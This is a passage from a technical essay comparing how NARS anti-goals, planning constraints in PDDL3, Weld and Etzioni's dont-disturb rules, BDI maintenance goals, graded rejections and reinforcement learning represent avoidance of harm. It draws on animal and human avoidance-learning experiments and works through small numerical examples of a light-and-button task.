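The gap after the comma stands for the interval. A confidence of 0.67 corresponds to two observations (own calculation). From then on, the agent anticipates hurt whenever the light comes on.

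During motor babbling, it sometimes presses at that moment, and no hurt comes. Because the agent expected hurt, the failed anticipation gives it something to record, ¬hurt ⟨1.0; 0.5⟩. By induction it forms

(light, ↑press) ⇒ ¬hurt ⟨1.0; 0.31⟩

This belief grows stronger with each further case, and Xu gives it an illustrative final confidence of 0.99. The value of 0.31 corresponds to 0.45 units of evidence. If each press under the light adds that much, reaching 0.99 would take 220 presses. Forty presses, about as many as 80 cycles of random pressing could contain, would give 0.95, and the agent would act the same way at either level (own calculation).

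An agent has to expect hurt before it can learn that pressing prevents it. If an agent happened to press every time the light came on, from the start, it would never be hurt and so would never come to expect hurt. It could not notice that hurt was missing, so it would not know that pressing helped (own argument).

The other half of the contrast concerns what happens when the agent does *not* press, and a NARS does not normally record this. At any moment there are countless things an agent is not doing. The cook who isn't turning the knob also isn't whistling or feeding the ducks, and a system with limited resources can't keep a file on each omission. Xu's contrastive rule picks out the omissions worth recording. It leads the system to form the concept (light, ¬↑press), under which evidence can then accumulate. Xu calls this step indispensable. The agent learns

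(light, ¬↑press) ⇒ hurt ⟨1.0; 0.99⟩

and the contrastive rule combines the two beliefs into

(light, ↑press) ⇒ ↑prevent(hurt) ⟨1.0; 0.98⟩

The rest is the backward inference that led from food to a press, with ↑prevent(hurt) in the place of food:

hurt¡ ⟨1.0; 0.9⟩ gives ↑prevent(hurt)! ⟨1.0; 0.9⟩

(light, ↑press) ⇒ ↑prevent(hurt) ⟨1.0; 0.98⟩ and ↑prevent(hurt)! ⟨1.0; 0.9⟩ give (light, ↑press)! ⟨1.0; 0.88⟩

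(light, ↑press)! ⟨1.0; 0.88⟩ and light ⟨1.0; 0.9⟩ give ↑press! ⟨1.0; 0.79⟩

The agent presses, and its desire to press is almost as strong as in the food task, where the confidence was 0.8. Prevention takes longer to learn than pursuit, but once learned, it motivates the agent almost as strongly.

Learning what follows waiting is also painful, because the agent finds out by waiting and getting hurt. If the agent would not survive the harm, its belief about waiting would have to come from outside, for instance from an instruction (own argument).

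### Holding back to keep food

The fourth case study mirrors the third. Food follows the light unless the agent presses the button. The agent learns (light, ↑press) ⇒ ↑prevent(food) ⟨1.0; 0.98⟩ in the same way as before, from failed anticipations of food and a record of what happens when it waits. Its goal, food!, yields the anti-goal ↑prevent(food)¡, and the two deductions end in ↑press¡ ⟨1.0; 0.79⟩, so the agent does not press the button.

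On its own, F_ded gives the agent no reason against a press that stops food from arriving, just as it gives none against whistling, which does not affect food. Comparing each action with waiting tells them apart, because food would have come if the agent had not pressed, whereas not whistling would have made no difference (own argument).

However, the fourth case does not help the agent with the jammed hopper. Its presses stop the food only one time in ten, so "pressing prevents food" has a frequency of 0.1, and the two deductions reduce its confidence to about 0.01. The firm desire to press stays at ⟨0.9; 0.88⟩ (own calculation). ↑prevent counts seriously against an action only if the action stops the food more than half the time.

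### The simulation

Xu ran all four cases with the same set-up as the food task, with 80 cycles of babbling followed by 80 driven by the agent's goals. The external score now also loses a point each time the agent is hurt.

| Case | Given | Derived | Behavior after cycle 80 | Running score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Press for food | food! | ↑press! | presses | keeps rising |
| 2. Hold back to avoid hurt | hurt¡ | ↑press¡ | does nothing | nearly flat |
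| 3. Press to avoid hurt | hurt¡ | ↑press! | presses | nearly flat |
| 4. Hold back for food | food! | ↑press¡ | does nothing | keeps rising |

In the two hurt cases, most of the losses occurred during the babbling phase. The same input, hurt¡, leads the agent to press in one world and stay still in another, and a notation for avoidance should allow both.

The runs show that the rules derive what they should in a minimal system, but they show little beyond that. The system has one action, one condition and two results, so there are only two possible facts about prevention to learn. A system with 50 actions, 100 conditions and 20 results would have 100,000, each with its own omissions to record (own calculation). Xu does not report the number of repeated runs or how many cycles the agent needed to learn each case.

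Even if Xu had run an agent with a negated goal, these four cases might not have exposed its fault (own argument). Cases 1 and 4 start from food!, so there is no avoidance to represent. In Case 3, an agent with ¬hurt! would use the belief (light, ↑press) ⇒ ¬hurt directly, derive ↑press! ⟨1.0; 0.8⟩, and correctly press. In Case 2, pressing under the light always hurts, so ¬hurt! would give the agent no reason to press there. The agent would go wrong only if it had also learned that pressing in the dark leads to no hurt, the belief that produced the paradox. An agent that had no goal and did nothing after babbling would also pass Cases 2 and 4, because only Cases 1 and 3 require action.

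The earlier experiments in *Machine Psychology* (Johansson, 2024) tested ONA, a NARS, with methods from animal learning. ONA learned to choose the correct one of two stimuli, to switch when the experimenter reversed the rewards, and to choose according to a further cue. None of the tasks involved a harm to avoid.

### How can an event that doesn't happen teach anything?

Psychologists met the same difficulty in animal experiments. In a typical one, a tone warns a rat of a shock, which the rat can cancel by pressing a lever in time. Rats learn to do this even though nothing happens after a successful press. *Safety out of control*, a review of dopamine's part in defensive behavior, describes the problem as explaining how the nonoccurrence of an aversive event, "a ubiquitous condition", can reinforce behavior. A rat goes without a shock nearly all the time, whatever it is doing, so the absence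 of shock should reinforce either everything the rat does or nothing.

Behaviorists faced a further obstacle. *Avoidance learning* (Krypotos, Effting and colleagues, 2015) explains that, under the principles of the time, a shock that never came could not cause a lever press.

In Orval Mowrer's two-factor theory, a drop in fear, rather than the absence of a shock, reinforces avoidance. The animal first learns to fear the tone because shocks follow it. It then learns to end the tone or move away from it, because doing so reduces its fear. On this theory, the animal is escaping from the tone, and avoiding the shock is a by-product.

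The theory was popular for decades, but it predicts that avoidance should stop when fear does. Krypotos and colleagues describe an experiment by Richard Solomon and others with dogs that had learned to jump a barrier when a buzzer sounded. The experimenters turned the shock off for good and kept sounding the buzzer, which normally extinguishes fear, but the dogs went on jumping long afterward. Animals also learn to avoid shocks that come at fixed intervals without warning, and when there is a warning, they learn even if their response does not end it.

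To explain the dogs' behavior, Martin Seligman and James Johnston proposed that an animal in such an experiment learns to expect a shock if it does not respond and no shock if it does, and that it prefers no shock. A dog that always jumps never finds out that staying put has become safe, so it continues to expect a shock if it stays.

These two expectancies are the two halves of Xu's contrastive rule, although he does not cite the theory. His agent should also persist as the dogs did (own argument). Once it presses every time the light comes on, it gathers no more evidence about waiting. If somebody disconnected whatever causes the hurt, the belief (light, ¬↑press) ⇒ hurt would keep its 99 units of positive evidence, and the agent would press indefinitely. The agent would need 99 units of contrary evidence, all from waiting, to bring the belief's frequency down to one half (own calculation).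 Therapists can treat the same problem in phobias with response prevention, in which they block the escape so that the patient discovers that no harm follows. An agent could get the same benefit by occasionally waiting at random.

The two accounts differ in how expectancies lead to action. Seligman and Johnston's animal compares two expected outcomes and chooses the better one. Xu's agent acts only when a goal is strong enough, so it needs ↑prevent to create a goal from an aversion.

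Later work has kept both the expectancies and part of Mowrer's idea that a positive event stands in for the missing one. Peter Lovibond extended Seligman and Johnston's theory by treating the expectancies as explicit, reasoned knowledge, so people can also acquire them by instruction. Krypotos and colleagues judge that his model accounts for most of the findings. *Safety out of control* treats safety itself as desirable. An animal that expects a shock and doesn't get one is better off than it expected, and that difference can strengthen whatever it has just done. The cancelled shock resembles Xu's failed anticipation, since an absence is informative only when something was expected. The review adds that such accounts have neglected innate defenses, such as freezing, and whether the animal has any control over the danger.

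Signals of safety seem to reinforce avoidance in people too. In *Safety signals reinforce instrumental avoidance in humans*, Fisher and Urcelay (2024) trained participants to press the space bar when certain striped patterns signaled an unpleasant image. A successful press cancelled the image and brought up a colored square. The test used new patterns, halfway between the dangerous and the harmless ones, and showed no unpleasant images. In the first experiment, 72 participants pressed more for a pattern when pressing produced the square than when it produced nothing. Participants also pressed more for the trained signal in three of the other four experiments. The exception compared the trained square with a square of another color, which participants may have taken for the same thing.

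A brain-imaging study, *The Neural Basis of Avoidance Learning and Its Relation to Safety Processing*, suggests that the brain regions involved in avoidance change with practice. Early learning engaged parts of the midbrain and striatum, while established avoidance engaged areas of the cortex that also respond to safety.

### Acting and holding back in people

Xu looks for support in an experiment that independently varied the same two things as his cases, whether to act and whether the stakes are good or bad. Guitart-Masip, Huys and colleagues (2012), in *Go and no-go learning in reward and punishment*, tested 47 adults, 30 of them in a brain scanner. On each trial, participants saw one of four abstract images and then a circle on one side of the screen. They could press a key for that side ("go") or do nothing ("no-go"). Two images offered a chance to win £1, and the other two carried a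 risk of losing £1. Within each pair, the right choice was to press for one image and to do nothing for the other. Nobody told the participants which was which. Each image appeared in 60 trials. The right choice led to the better outcome 80% of the time, and the wrong choice did so 20% of the time.

Participants were better at learning to press for a reward than to avoid a loss, and better at learning to hold back to avoid a loss than to gain a reward. This interaction between action and stakes was clear (F(1,45) = 40.15, p < 0.001), while whether the stake was a reward or a loss made no reliable difference on its own. A learner that only compared the outcomes of its two responses would have found all four images equally hard (own argument). Only 26 of the 47 participants mastered all four images by the researchers' criterion, which included 80% correct choices in the second half for each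 image.

*Acute stress selectively impairs learning to act* later replicated the pattern and gives the share of correct choices, averaged over all its participants:

| Task | Xu's counterpart | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Press to win | Case 1 | 87.6% |
| Hold back to avoid losing | Case 2 | 77.8% |
| Press to avoid losing | Case 3 | 77.0% |
| Hold back to win | Case 4 | 58.3% |

The largest replication, *Change, stability, and instability in the Pavlovian guidance of behaviour* (Moutoussis, Bullmore and colleagues, 2018), tested 817 people aged 14 to 24 and retested 556 of them about 18 months later. The group showed the effect both times, but a person's first score only weakly predicted the second. The most recent replication, *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research* (Zorowitz, Karni and colleagues, 2025), ran online and turned the task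 into a game about repairing robots. Among 103 participants, the effect fell by half or more after the first session, perhaps because they had worked out that each "go" robot came with a "no-go" partner. With a less predictable set of robots and 110 new participants, the effect was larger and persisted over all three sessions.

Xu points out that the two easier tasks correspond to his Cases 1 and 2, in which the agent reasons directly from a goal or an anti-goal. The two harder tasks correspond to Cases 3 and 4, in which the agent must first learn a fact about prevention from failed anticipations and a contrast. Xu thinks the result supports his distinction, but he acknowledges that the experimenters explain it by a very different mechanism.

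Their explanation is a Pavlovian bias, a built-in tendency to act when one expects something good and to freeze when one expects something bad, whether or not it helps. In their best-fitting model, the pull towards pressing for a given image is

W(go) = Q(go) + b + πV

Q(go) is what the person has learned about the results of pressing for that image, and b is a constant inclination to press. V is how well the image has turned out overall, whatever the response, and π is the strength of the Pavlovian bias. For the image that requires a press to avoid a loss, V is negative even if the person never makes a mistake, because one correct choice in five still loses money. The πV term then makes the person less likely to press, even though pressing is the correct response.

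Several details favor this explanation over Xu's. Prevention is hard for Xu's agent partly because it has to notice that something did not happen, but for the participants, a yellow bar marked every trial without a win or a loss. In Zorowitz and colleagues' game, every outcome was an explicit number of points, and the effect still appeared.

A difficulty in learning should also disappear once there is nothing left to learn. Guitart-Masip and colleagues report that in their earlier study, participants knew the rules from the start and practiced until they were highly accurate, but the threat of a loss still impaired their pressing. Those participants did not have trouble holding back for a reward, so a learning account may fit that difficulty better than it fits the impaired pressing.

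People at first find it much harder to hold back for a reward than to press to avoid a loss, though Xu describes the learning in Cases 3 and 4 as symmetric. In the early trials of Moutoussis and colleagues' first session, participants did 18 percentage points worse at holding back for a reward, and they caught up only later. A constant inclination to press would explain the gap, but Xu's agent holds back by default.

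Running the task with and without the yellow bar could distinguish between the two explanations (own proposal). If the difficulty lies in registering absences, a blank screen should make Cases 3 and 4 harder and widen the gap between them and the easier tasks. If the cause is a Pavlovian bias, which depends on whether people expect a gain or a loss, the gap should stay much the same as long as they still learn what each image is worth.

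## Avoidance as a constraint, a maintenance goal or a graded rejection

A NARS picks one action at a time, whereas a planner works out a whole sequence of actions before it carries out the first. A designer who tells a planner to avoid something therefore also has to specify whether that thing must be absent at the end, at some point, or throughout.

### Lighting a fire and putting it out

A classical planner starts from a description of the initial state, a list of actions with their preconditions and effects, and a goal. It searches for a plan, a sequence of actions after which the goal holds. Only the final state has to satisfy the goal.

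Suppose a kitchen robot has the goal "hot soup and no fire". It can set fire to a pile of newspapers under the pot, wait until the soup is hot, and pour water on the flames. At the end the soup is hot and nothing is burning, so the plan is valid. If the goal is only "no fire" and nothing is burning yet, the planner can return an empty plan. But lighting a fire and putting it out is also valid, and only a preference for short plans keeps the planner from choosing it.

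Temporal logic has separate symbols for the different demands. □ means "in every state from now on", and ◇ means "in at least one state, now or later". The table compares an ordinary end-state goal with the two formulas a designer might write for avoiding fire (own calculation):

| What happens | No fire at the end | ◇¬fire | □¬fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing ever burns | true | true | true |
| The robot lights a fire and puts it out | true | true | false |
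| The robot lights a fire and leaves it burning | false | true | false |
| A fire is already burning and the robot puts it out | true | true | false |

◇¬fire is the weakest of the three, since it requires only that there be no fire at some moment. A robot that burns the house down still satisfies it, because nothing was burning before the robot started the fire.

The formulas differ in where the "not" goes. □¬fire puts it inside "always" and is equivalent to ¬◇fire, "there is never a fire". ◇¬fire is equivalent to ¬□fire, which puts it outside "always" and so denies only that the fire burns in every state. A designer who writes "eventually no fire" to mean "never a fire" makes much the same mistake as one who writes (¬hurt)! for an aversion to hurt (own argument).

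### Constraints on the whole plan

Planners that compete in the International Planning Competition read their problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Up to version 2.2, PDDL tested goals only in the final state. Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, extended the language so that a goal can apply to the trajectory, the entire sequence of states that a plan passes through. A designer can now write

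(always (not (fire)))

for □¬fire. The operator *sometime* corresponds to ◇, and others set deadlines or fix the order of events. One of Gerevini and Long's examples is that a fragile block must never have anything on top of it. They also let designers put constraints next to the list of actions, for safety conditions and legal rules that an agent could physically break but that every plan must respect.

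A planner can enforce such a constraint by adding preconditions to its actions. Bonassi, Gerevini and colleagues (2021), in *On Planning with Qualitative State-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL3 by Compiling them Away*, do this with an operation called regression. For a formula φ and an action a, regression finds the condition R(φ, a) that has to hold before a for φ to hold after it. For a single event such as hurt, it works like this:

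R(hurt, ↑press) = (pressing causes hurt) ∨ (hurt already holds and pressing does not remove it)

If pressing causes hurt exactly when the light is on, and never removes existing hurt, then hurt holds after pressing exactly when light ∨ hurt held before. To enforce □¬hurt, the translation adds the negation of that condition as a precondition, so the planner may press only if ¬light ∧ ¬hurt (own calculation).

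A planner with this precondition does what Xu expects of a rational subject. It can't press when the light is on, and without some other goal it has no reason to press in the dark. If its goal is to get food and pressing brings food, it can press in the dark but has to find another way to get it when the light is on.

Bonassi and colleagues treat "always" and "sometime" constraints differently. An "always" constraint such as □¬fire only removes options. Once a plan has broken it, no later action can repair the plan, so the planner discards every plan that starts that way. A "sometime" constraint such as ◇¬fire gives the planner an intermediate goal to reach.

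The search can still take a long time. Bonassi and colleagues tested six methods on 416 problems, with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. Their own method solved 311, the next best 235 and the worst 19. Prohibitions may be easier to handle than other constraints. In the one set of problems for which they report only "always" constraints, two planners that directly handle PDDL3 solved 89 of 90 problems, though a third solved none.

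The method also needs more certain knowledge than the agent in the paradox had. Classical planning assumes that an action always has the same effect in the same circumstances, so it cannot represent a rule such as "pressing hurts 70% of the time". The designer has to replace this with "pressing always hurts", which forbids the press, or "pressing never hurts", which allows it.

PDDL3 constraints describe states, so a designer can forbid being hurt but can't directly write "never press under the light". Gerevini and Long saw the value of constraints on actions but left them out. A later paper, *Planning with Qualitative Action-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL*, adds them. Action constraints would suit a designer who knows a button is dangerous but can't describe what it does. But a ban on pressing doesn't stop the agent from getting hurt in some other way (own argument).

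### Where "never" is too strong or too short

If the constraint already fails in the initial state, Bonassi and colleagues' procedure reports that the problem has no solution. A robot given the constraint □¬fire when the kitchen is already burning therefore gets no plan, not even one for putting the fire out.

The constraint also covers only the states in the plan. Suppose hurt follows the light unless the agent presses, as in Xu's third case. The designer can model this with an action *wait* that causes hurt when the light is on, and the constraint then forbids waiting while it is on. But a planner with no other goal can still return the empty plan, which satisfies the constraint because it ends before the hurt arrives. The designer has to add a goal that extends the plan past that point, such as "it is noon". Pressing is then the only way to reach noon unhurt (own argument).

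Soft constraints help when a constraint is too strong. In PDDL3, a designer can label a constraint as a *preference* and give it a weight, the penalty for breaking it. In one of Gerevini and Long's examples, three preferences have the weights 10, 5 and 1. One plan breaks the preferences with weights 10 and 1, for a total penalty of 11, and another breaks those with weights 5 and 1, for a total of 6, so the planner prefers the second plan. With a soft constraint against fire, the robot in the burning kitchen would at least get a plan.

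The robot might not get a good plan. PDDL3 checks whether a plan breaks a constraint but doesn't measure by how much, so a fire that lasts a minute gets the same penalty as one that lasts all day. Once the robot can no longer avoid the penalty, the constraint gives it no reason to put the fire out quickly (own argument). Gerevini and Long list degrees of violation, such as how long a constraint fails, among possible extensions.

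Choosing the weights is also hard. If avoiding fire should always matter more than saving time, its weight has to exceed the largest possible time penalty, which the designer may not know. Gerevini and Long suggest measuring time as 1 − 1/t, where t is the plan's total time. This stays below 1 however long the plan takes, so if the penalty for a fire is 1, time only affects the choice between plans that both avoid fire or both cause one.

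### Not making things worse

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994), published twelve years before PDDL3, proposed a rule that covers only harm that the agent itself causes. The title comes from Isaac Asimov, whose fictional robots may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. In one of the paper's examples, a software agent that has to bring disk use below 90% deletes irreplaceable files that nobody has backed up.

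They add two kinds of condition to classical planning. *dont-disturb(C)* tells the agent never to make C false. Write W₀ for the initial state and Wⱼ for the state after the plan's j-th action. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every j and every instance of C,

if C holds in W₀, then C holds in Wⱼ

The "if" makes this weaker than □C. When the kitchen is already burning, dont-disturb(¬fire) requires nothing of the robot, which is free to put the fire out. Any set of these conditions is consistent, because an agent can satisfy them all by doing nothing. A set of ordinary constraints can be inconsistent, and Weld and Etzioni point out that no general procedure can check for this.

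But the definition covers only conditions that hold in the initial state. The robot could therefore put out a fire that was burning at the start and later light a new one without violating dont-disturb(¬fire) (own argument).

*restore(C)* is for things the agent may disturb as long as it restores them afterwards, such as drawers and compressed files. If C held at the start, it must also hold at the end, unless the agent's goal rules it out. A robot that lights a fire and puts it out satisfies *restore(¬fire)*. A designer would want that for a campfire but not for a pile of newspapers in the kitchen. The agent's goal takes priority over *restore* but not over *dont-disturb*.

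To enforce dont-disturb, the planner checks each action before adding it to the plan. If an effect of the action would break a condition, it has four ways to respond:

- It *disavows* the effect if that effect was already true in the initial state, so that the action changes nothing.
- It *confronts* the effect if it comes about only under some condition, by making sure that the condition is false when the agent acts.
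- It *evades* the violation by making something else true that keeps C true anyway.
- It *refuses* to add the action and looks for another.

The condition for the files is that each one is on tape or still exists. The planner cannot disavow a deletion, because the file exists, and cannot confront it, because deleting always removes the file. It can evade the problem by copying the file to tape first, and otherwise it has to refuse.

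In the button example, suppose the agent wants food, pressing the button brings food, and pressing hurts when the light is on. Under dont-disturb(¬hurt), the planner can confront the hurt by adding the goal ¬light for the moment of the press. It might cover the lamp and then press (own calculation). The agent now has a negated goal, but only because it already had a reason to press. If it didn't want food, it would never consider pressing, and so would never set out to cover the lamp.

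This check takes little computation, and the amount grows with the number of the action's effects multiplied by the length of the conditions. Its effect on the search as a whole is harder to predict, as Weld and Etzioni admit. Refusing actions leaves fewer plans to look through, but the planner may have to search much deeper for a safe one and may never finish.

For restore, the planner first finds a plan for the goal and then adds clean-up goals, dropping those it can't achieve. This works if most actions are easy to reverse. It can fail if two actions would serve the goal equally well and the planner happens to choose the one whose effects can't be reversed.

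### Harm the agent did not cause

Weld and Etzioni assume that the agent is the only cause of change in its world, so dont-disturb gives it no reason to press in Xu's third case. The agent can stand still and get hurt even though none of its actions made ¬hurt false (own argument). Asimov's clause about inaction is stricter because it also forbids allowing harm by failing to act.

They suggest adding a term to the conditions to specify whose actions the agent should watch: its own, those of a user named Sam, or everyone's. But they see several problems with this. The agent doesn't know what Sam is trying to do, so it might undo his work or tidy up before he has finished. Users would probably find this extremely annoying. And an agent with incomplete information might turn down useful work because it spends all its time looking for dangers it could prevent.

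### Goals that stay in force

Programmers who build agents for changing environments often use the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. A BDI agent has beliefs, goals, and a library of plans that a programmer wrote in advance. Yadav and Sardina (2012), in *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics*, write each plan in the library as φ[α]ψ, which means that α is a reasonable way to achieve ψ when the agent believes φ. A programmer who knows about the light can write (¬light)[↑press]food, and the agent will press for food only in the dark. The condition ¬light stops the agent from neglecting the light, as the agent did in the paradox, but only because the programmer had already thought of the light (own argument).

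The most common kind of goal is an achievement goal, such as reaching a destination. In *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems*, Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues require an agent to drop such a goal as soon as it is achieved. If it is already achieved at the start, the goal succeeds and the agent does nothing.

If the goal is "not hurt", this rule would stop the paradox in most cases, as would the similar check that Hahm and colleagues describe for NARS. But an unhurt agent would also drop the goal, leaving it without protection when danger comes a minute later (own argument).

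A maintenance goal stays in force. Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff (2008) describe the various kinds of goal by a common pattern of adopting, pursuing and dropping, and a maintenance goal differs from an achievement goal mainly in the last of these. The agent keeps it even while the condition holds, and may never drop it. Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, in *On the Life-Cycle of BDI Agent Goals*, define it as

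maintain(C, π, R, P, S, F)

C is the condition to maintain, and π is some method of prediction. If the agent believes that C is false, it adopts the recovery goal R. If it predicts that C will become false, it adopts the preventive goal P. The maintenance goal ends in success when S is true, or in failure when F is true.

A reactive maintenance goal uses only R, and a proactive one also uses P. Thangarajah and colleagues take this distinction from earlier work by Simon Duff and others, and note that most work on maintenance goals had developed only the reactive kind. In their example, three robots search for survivors of an air crash, and each must keep its battery charged. One has 30 minutes of charge left and expects to need at least 15 to reach its search area, so it recharges first. A purely reactive robot would have searched until its battery was too low, perhaps far from the base.

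### Maintaining "not hurt"

With maintain(¬hurt), the agent stays still in the paradox, whether the light is on or off. It is not hurt and doesn't expect to be, so it adopts neither R nor P.

A harder case is an agent that also wants food and has a plan to press for it under the light. A reactive maintenance goal doesn't stop the agent from pressing, and the agent starts to recover only after it gets hurt. To prevent this, the agent has to check whether pursuing its other goals would violate the condition it is maintaining. In *Quantifying the progress of goals in intelligent agents*, Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith (2022) develop estimates of how much of a resource each goal will use, partly for this purpose. If an agent knows that pursuing an achievement goal will violate a maintenance goal, they consider it rational to suspend or abort the achievement goal. When several goals together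 would cause the violation, the agent may be able to find a smaller set that is safe.

In Xu's third case, a proactive agent sees the light, predicts hurt, and adopts P. Thangarajah and colleagues require P to be an achievement goal, so it has to describe something that isn't true yet, for example that the agent no longer predicts hurt. "Not hurt" wouldn't work, because the agent is still unhurt at that moment, so the goal would succeed at once and the agent would do nothing. Such a goal is easy to find for the battery, because "fully charged" is a different state from "not yet empty" (own argument).

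The paradox can return through R. Suppose something else hurts the agent while the light is on. Because "not hurt" no longer holds, the agent adopts it as an achievement goal and looks for a means to achieve it. If it chose its means as a NARS does, it would press, because pressing has usually been followed by no hurt. A BDI agent avoids this mistake only if its programmer has written sensible plans for recovery. A maintenance goal limits when the agent looks for a means but does not improve how it chooses one (own argument).

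Similar designs are still in use. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes an architecture with a module that continuously checks the agent's operating conditions. When a condition fails, the module collects the goals that could restore it, keeps those that are feasible and permitted by the agent's norms, and picks the most useful one. If no goal could restore the condition, the agent forms no intention to correct it. The architecture's designers call this module proactive, but by Thangarajah and colleagues' definition it is reactive unless the failed condition is itself a warning. This is possible because the architecture allows conditions that come from AI monitors predicting a failure.

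### Avoidance in a requirements document

Engineers also have to write down what a system should avoid before anybody builds it. In KAOS, a method for requirements engineering associated above all with Axel van Lamsweerde, they classify goals by four patterns:

| Pattern | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Achieve | P ⇒ ◇Q | When someone orders soup, it is eventually hot |
| Cease | P ⇒ ◇¬Q | When the alarm sounds, the fire eventually goes out |
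| Maintain | P ⇒ □Q | Once the ring is lit, the fan stays on |
| Avoid | P ⇒ □¬Q | Once the robot is switched on, it never burns anyone |

Cease and Avoid use the two formulas from the fire example, and their different names make them hard to mix up. In KAOS, Achieve and Cease goals require the system to produce some behaviour, while Maintain and Avoid goals restrict the behaviour it may produce.

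For the button, the engineer would write an Avoid goal for hurt and then work out what could prevent the system from meeting it. KAOS calls these things obstacles, and one of them is pressing the button while the light is on. The engineer might disconnect the button while the light is on, add a way to recover, or weaken the goal if nothing can guarantee it. This takes a lot of analysis in advance and covers only the obstacles that somebody has thought of, but it deals with an unsatisfiable constraint while there is still time to change the design (own argument).

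KAOS also has the term "anti-goal", but uses it in the security part of the method for a goal of an attacker, such as learning somebody's card number. In Xu's sense, an anti-goal is something the agent itself is averse to, such as being hurt. An engineer using KAOS reasons backward from the anti-goal to find out how the attacker could succeed, then adds countermeasures.

### Desires and rejections on separate scales

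Constraints and maintenance goals usually either hold or fail. Ana Casali, Lluís Godo and Carles Sierra developed a graded BDI model in which attitudes have degrees between 0 and 1. For any outcome φ, D⁺φ measures how much the agent wants φ, and D⁻φ how much it rejects φ. If both are 0, the agent is indifferent.

Each degree is a guarantee about the worst case. D⁺(food) is the lowest degree to which the agent wants any state with food in it, and D⁻(hurt) is the lowest degree to which it rejects any state with hurt in it. It follows that the degree for "φ or ψ" is the smaller of the two separate degrees:

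D⁺(φ ∨ ψ) = min(D⁺φ, D⁺ψ)  and  D⁻(φ ∨ ψ) = min(D⁻φ, D⁻ψ)

Positive desires make the agent look for plans, and rejections rule some of those plans out. A plan qualifies if the agent can carry it out now, it leads to something the agent wants, and it does not lead to anything whose rejection exceeds a threshold. The agent then gives each remaining plan an intention degree, which depends on how much it wants the outcome, how firmly it believes the plan will work, and the plan's cost. A balanced agent can average these three values, counting a cost of c as 1 − c.

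Suppose the light is on, D⁺(food) is 0.8, D⁻(hurt) is 0.6, and the threshold for rejection is 0.5 (own calculation):

| Plan | Desire | Belief that it works | 1 − cost | Average | Leads to hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press now | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | yes |
| Cover the lamp, then press | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.80 | no |
| Fetch food from the store | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.70 | no |

Pressing straight away has the highest average, but the agent excludes it because of the hurt, so it covers the lamp first. If the threshold were 0.7, the rejection of hurt would have no effect and the agent would press straight away. Under this rule, a rejection either excludes an option or has no effect, even though the agent measures it by degrees (own argument).

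In the original paradox, the agent has D⁻(hurt) and no positive desire, so it never looks for a plan and stays still in both light and dark. The many harmless presses in its history don't change this. Under Xu's theorem, a low aversion to pressing is a high desire to press, which is why the agent again had a weak reason to press in the dark. If desire and rejection are on separate scales, a low rejection of pressing means only that the agent has little against it (own argument).

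For the same reason, a rejection can't make the agent act. In Xu's third case, the agent also needs a positive desire, such as a desire for the danger to be over. If the designer supplies D⁺(¬hurt), pressing counts as a plan whenever the agent believes that no hurt will follow it, which is how the paradox began (own argument).

An optional rule links the scales by preventing the agent from wanting any state by more than 1 minus the degree to which it rejects that state. The agent rejects food with hurt to a degree of at least 0.6, so it can want that state only up to 0.4. Since D⁺(food) is a worst case over all states with food, it also falls to 0.4, even when no hurt is expected. To keep a desire of 0.8, the designer must define it as a desire for food *without hurt* (own calculation).

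### When every option is bad

In all these examples, the agent has had at least one harmless option. Suppose now that pressing under the light is certain to hurt the agent, and that if it does not press, the room catches fire. The agent is to avoid both, and the designer considers the fire worse (own calculation):

| Representation | What the agent does | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| □¬hurt and □¬fire, with a goal that keeps the plan going | finds no plan | fire |
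| Soft constraints, with weights of 5 for hurt and 10 for fire | presses | hurt |
| dont-disturb for both | refuses to press | fire |
| Reactive maintenance goals | waits, then tries to put the fire out | fire |
| Proactive maintenance goals | foresees both harms and needs a priority between them | depends on the priority |
| Graded rejections, both above the threshold | does nothing | fire |
| Xu's anti-goals, with equal aversions of ⟨1.0; 0.9⟩ | gives pressing an expectation of 0.49 and does nothing | fire |

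Most of these agents let the room burn because they assume that doing nothing needs no justification. That is a reasonable default when the agent doesn't need to press the button, but a bad one when nothing else can prevent a fire. The planner with soft constraints chooses correctly because it counts the fire against waiting, just as it counts the hurt against pressing.

But the planner will also cause harm to achieve a goal when the weights favor it. If the designer gives a missed meal a weight of 20, the planner will set fire to the room whenever that is the only way to get lunch. Weld and Etzioni used strict priorities partly to avoid the computation needed to compare every plan with every other. One question they left open was whether an agent can handle trade-offs without that computation.

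## Avoidance in agents that learn from reward

An agent that learns from reward can easily choose between a painful press and a burning room. In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a number, the reward, after each action. It learns to choose the actions with the highest expected return, which is the total reward over time. If hurt gives −5 and fire gives −10, the agent learns to press rather than wait.

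Xu argues that a negative reward is not an anti-goal, because a reinforcement learner still takes the least bad action when every available action has a negative expected return, whereas a NARS stays still by default.

### Doing nothing as one of the options

Xu acknowledges that the designer can add a no-operation action, which lets the agent do nothing. This is enough to prevent the paradox. Suppose hurt gives −1 and everything else gives 0. Under the light, pressing has an expected reward of −0.7 and waiting has 0, so the agent waits. In the dark, both have 0, so it has no reason to press (own calculation). The agent with the goal ¬hurt! went wrong because it never compared pressing with waiting.

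The same comparison makes the agent act when acting prevents hurt. If hurt follows the light unless the agent presses, waiting gives −1 and pressing gives 0, so the agent presses without needing ↑prevent. Xu's contrastive rule left the pan handle that causes a burn on one evening in ten where it was, but this agent turns it in, because leaving it has an expected reward of −0.1 and turning it in gives 0 (own calculation).

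The learner still has to perceive the light. In the earlier variation where waiting in the dark hurts half the time, an agent that can't tell light from dark gets an average of −0.1 for pressing and −0.43 for waiting (own calculation), so it also presses in the light.

Xu is right that the two kinds of agent choose differently. A reinforcement learner treats doing nothing like any other option, so it acts whenever acting is even slightly better. But taking the least bad action is a defect only if the designer would prefer the agent to do nothing even when that leads to a worse outcome (own argument).

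### What the sign of a reward means

There is a stronger argument for Xu's conclusion. In many tasks the designer can make every reward positive without changing what the agent does.

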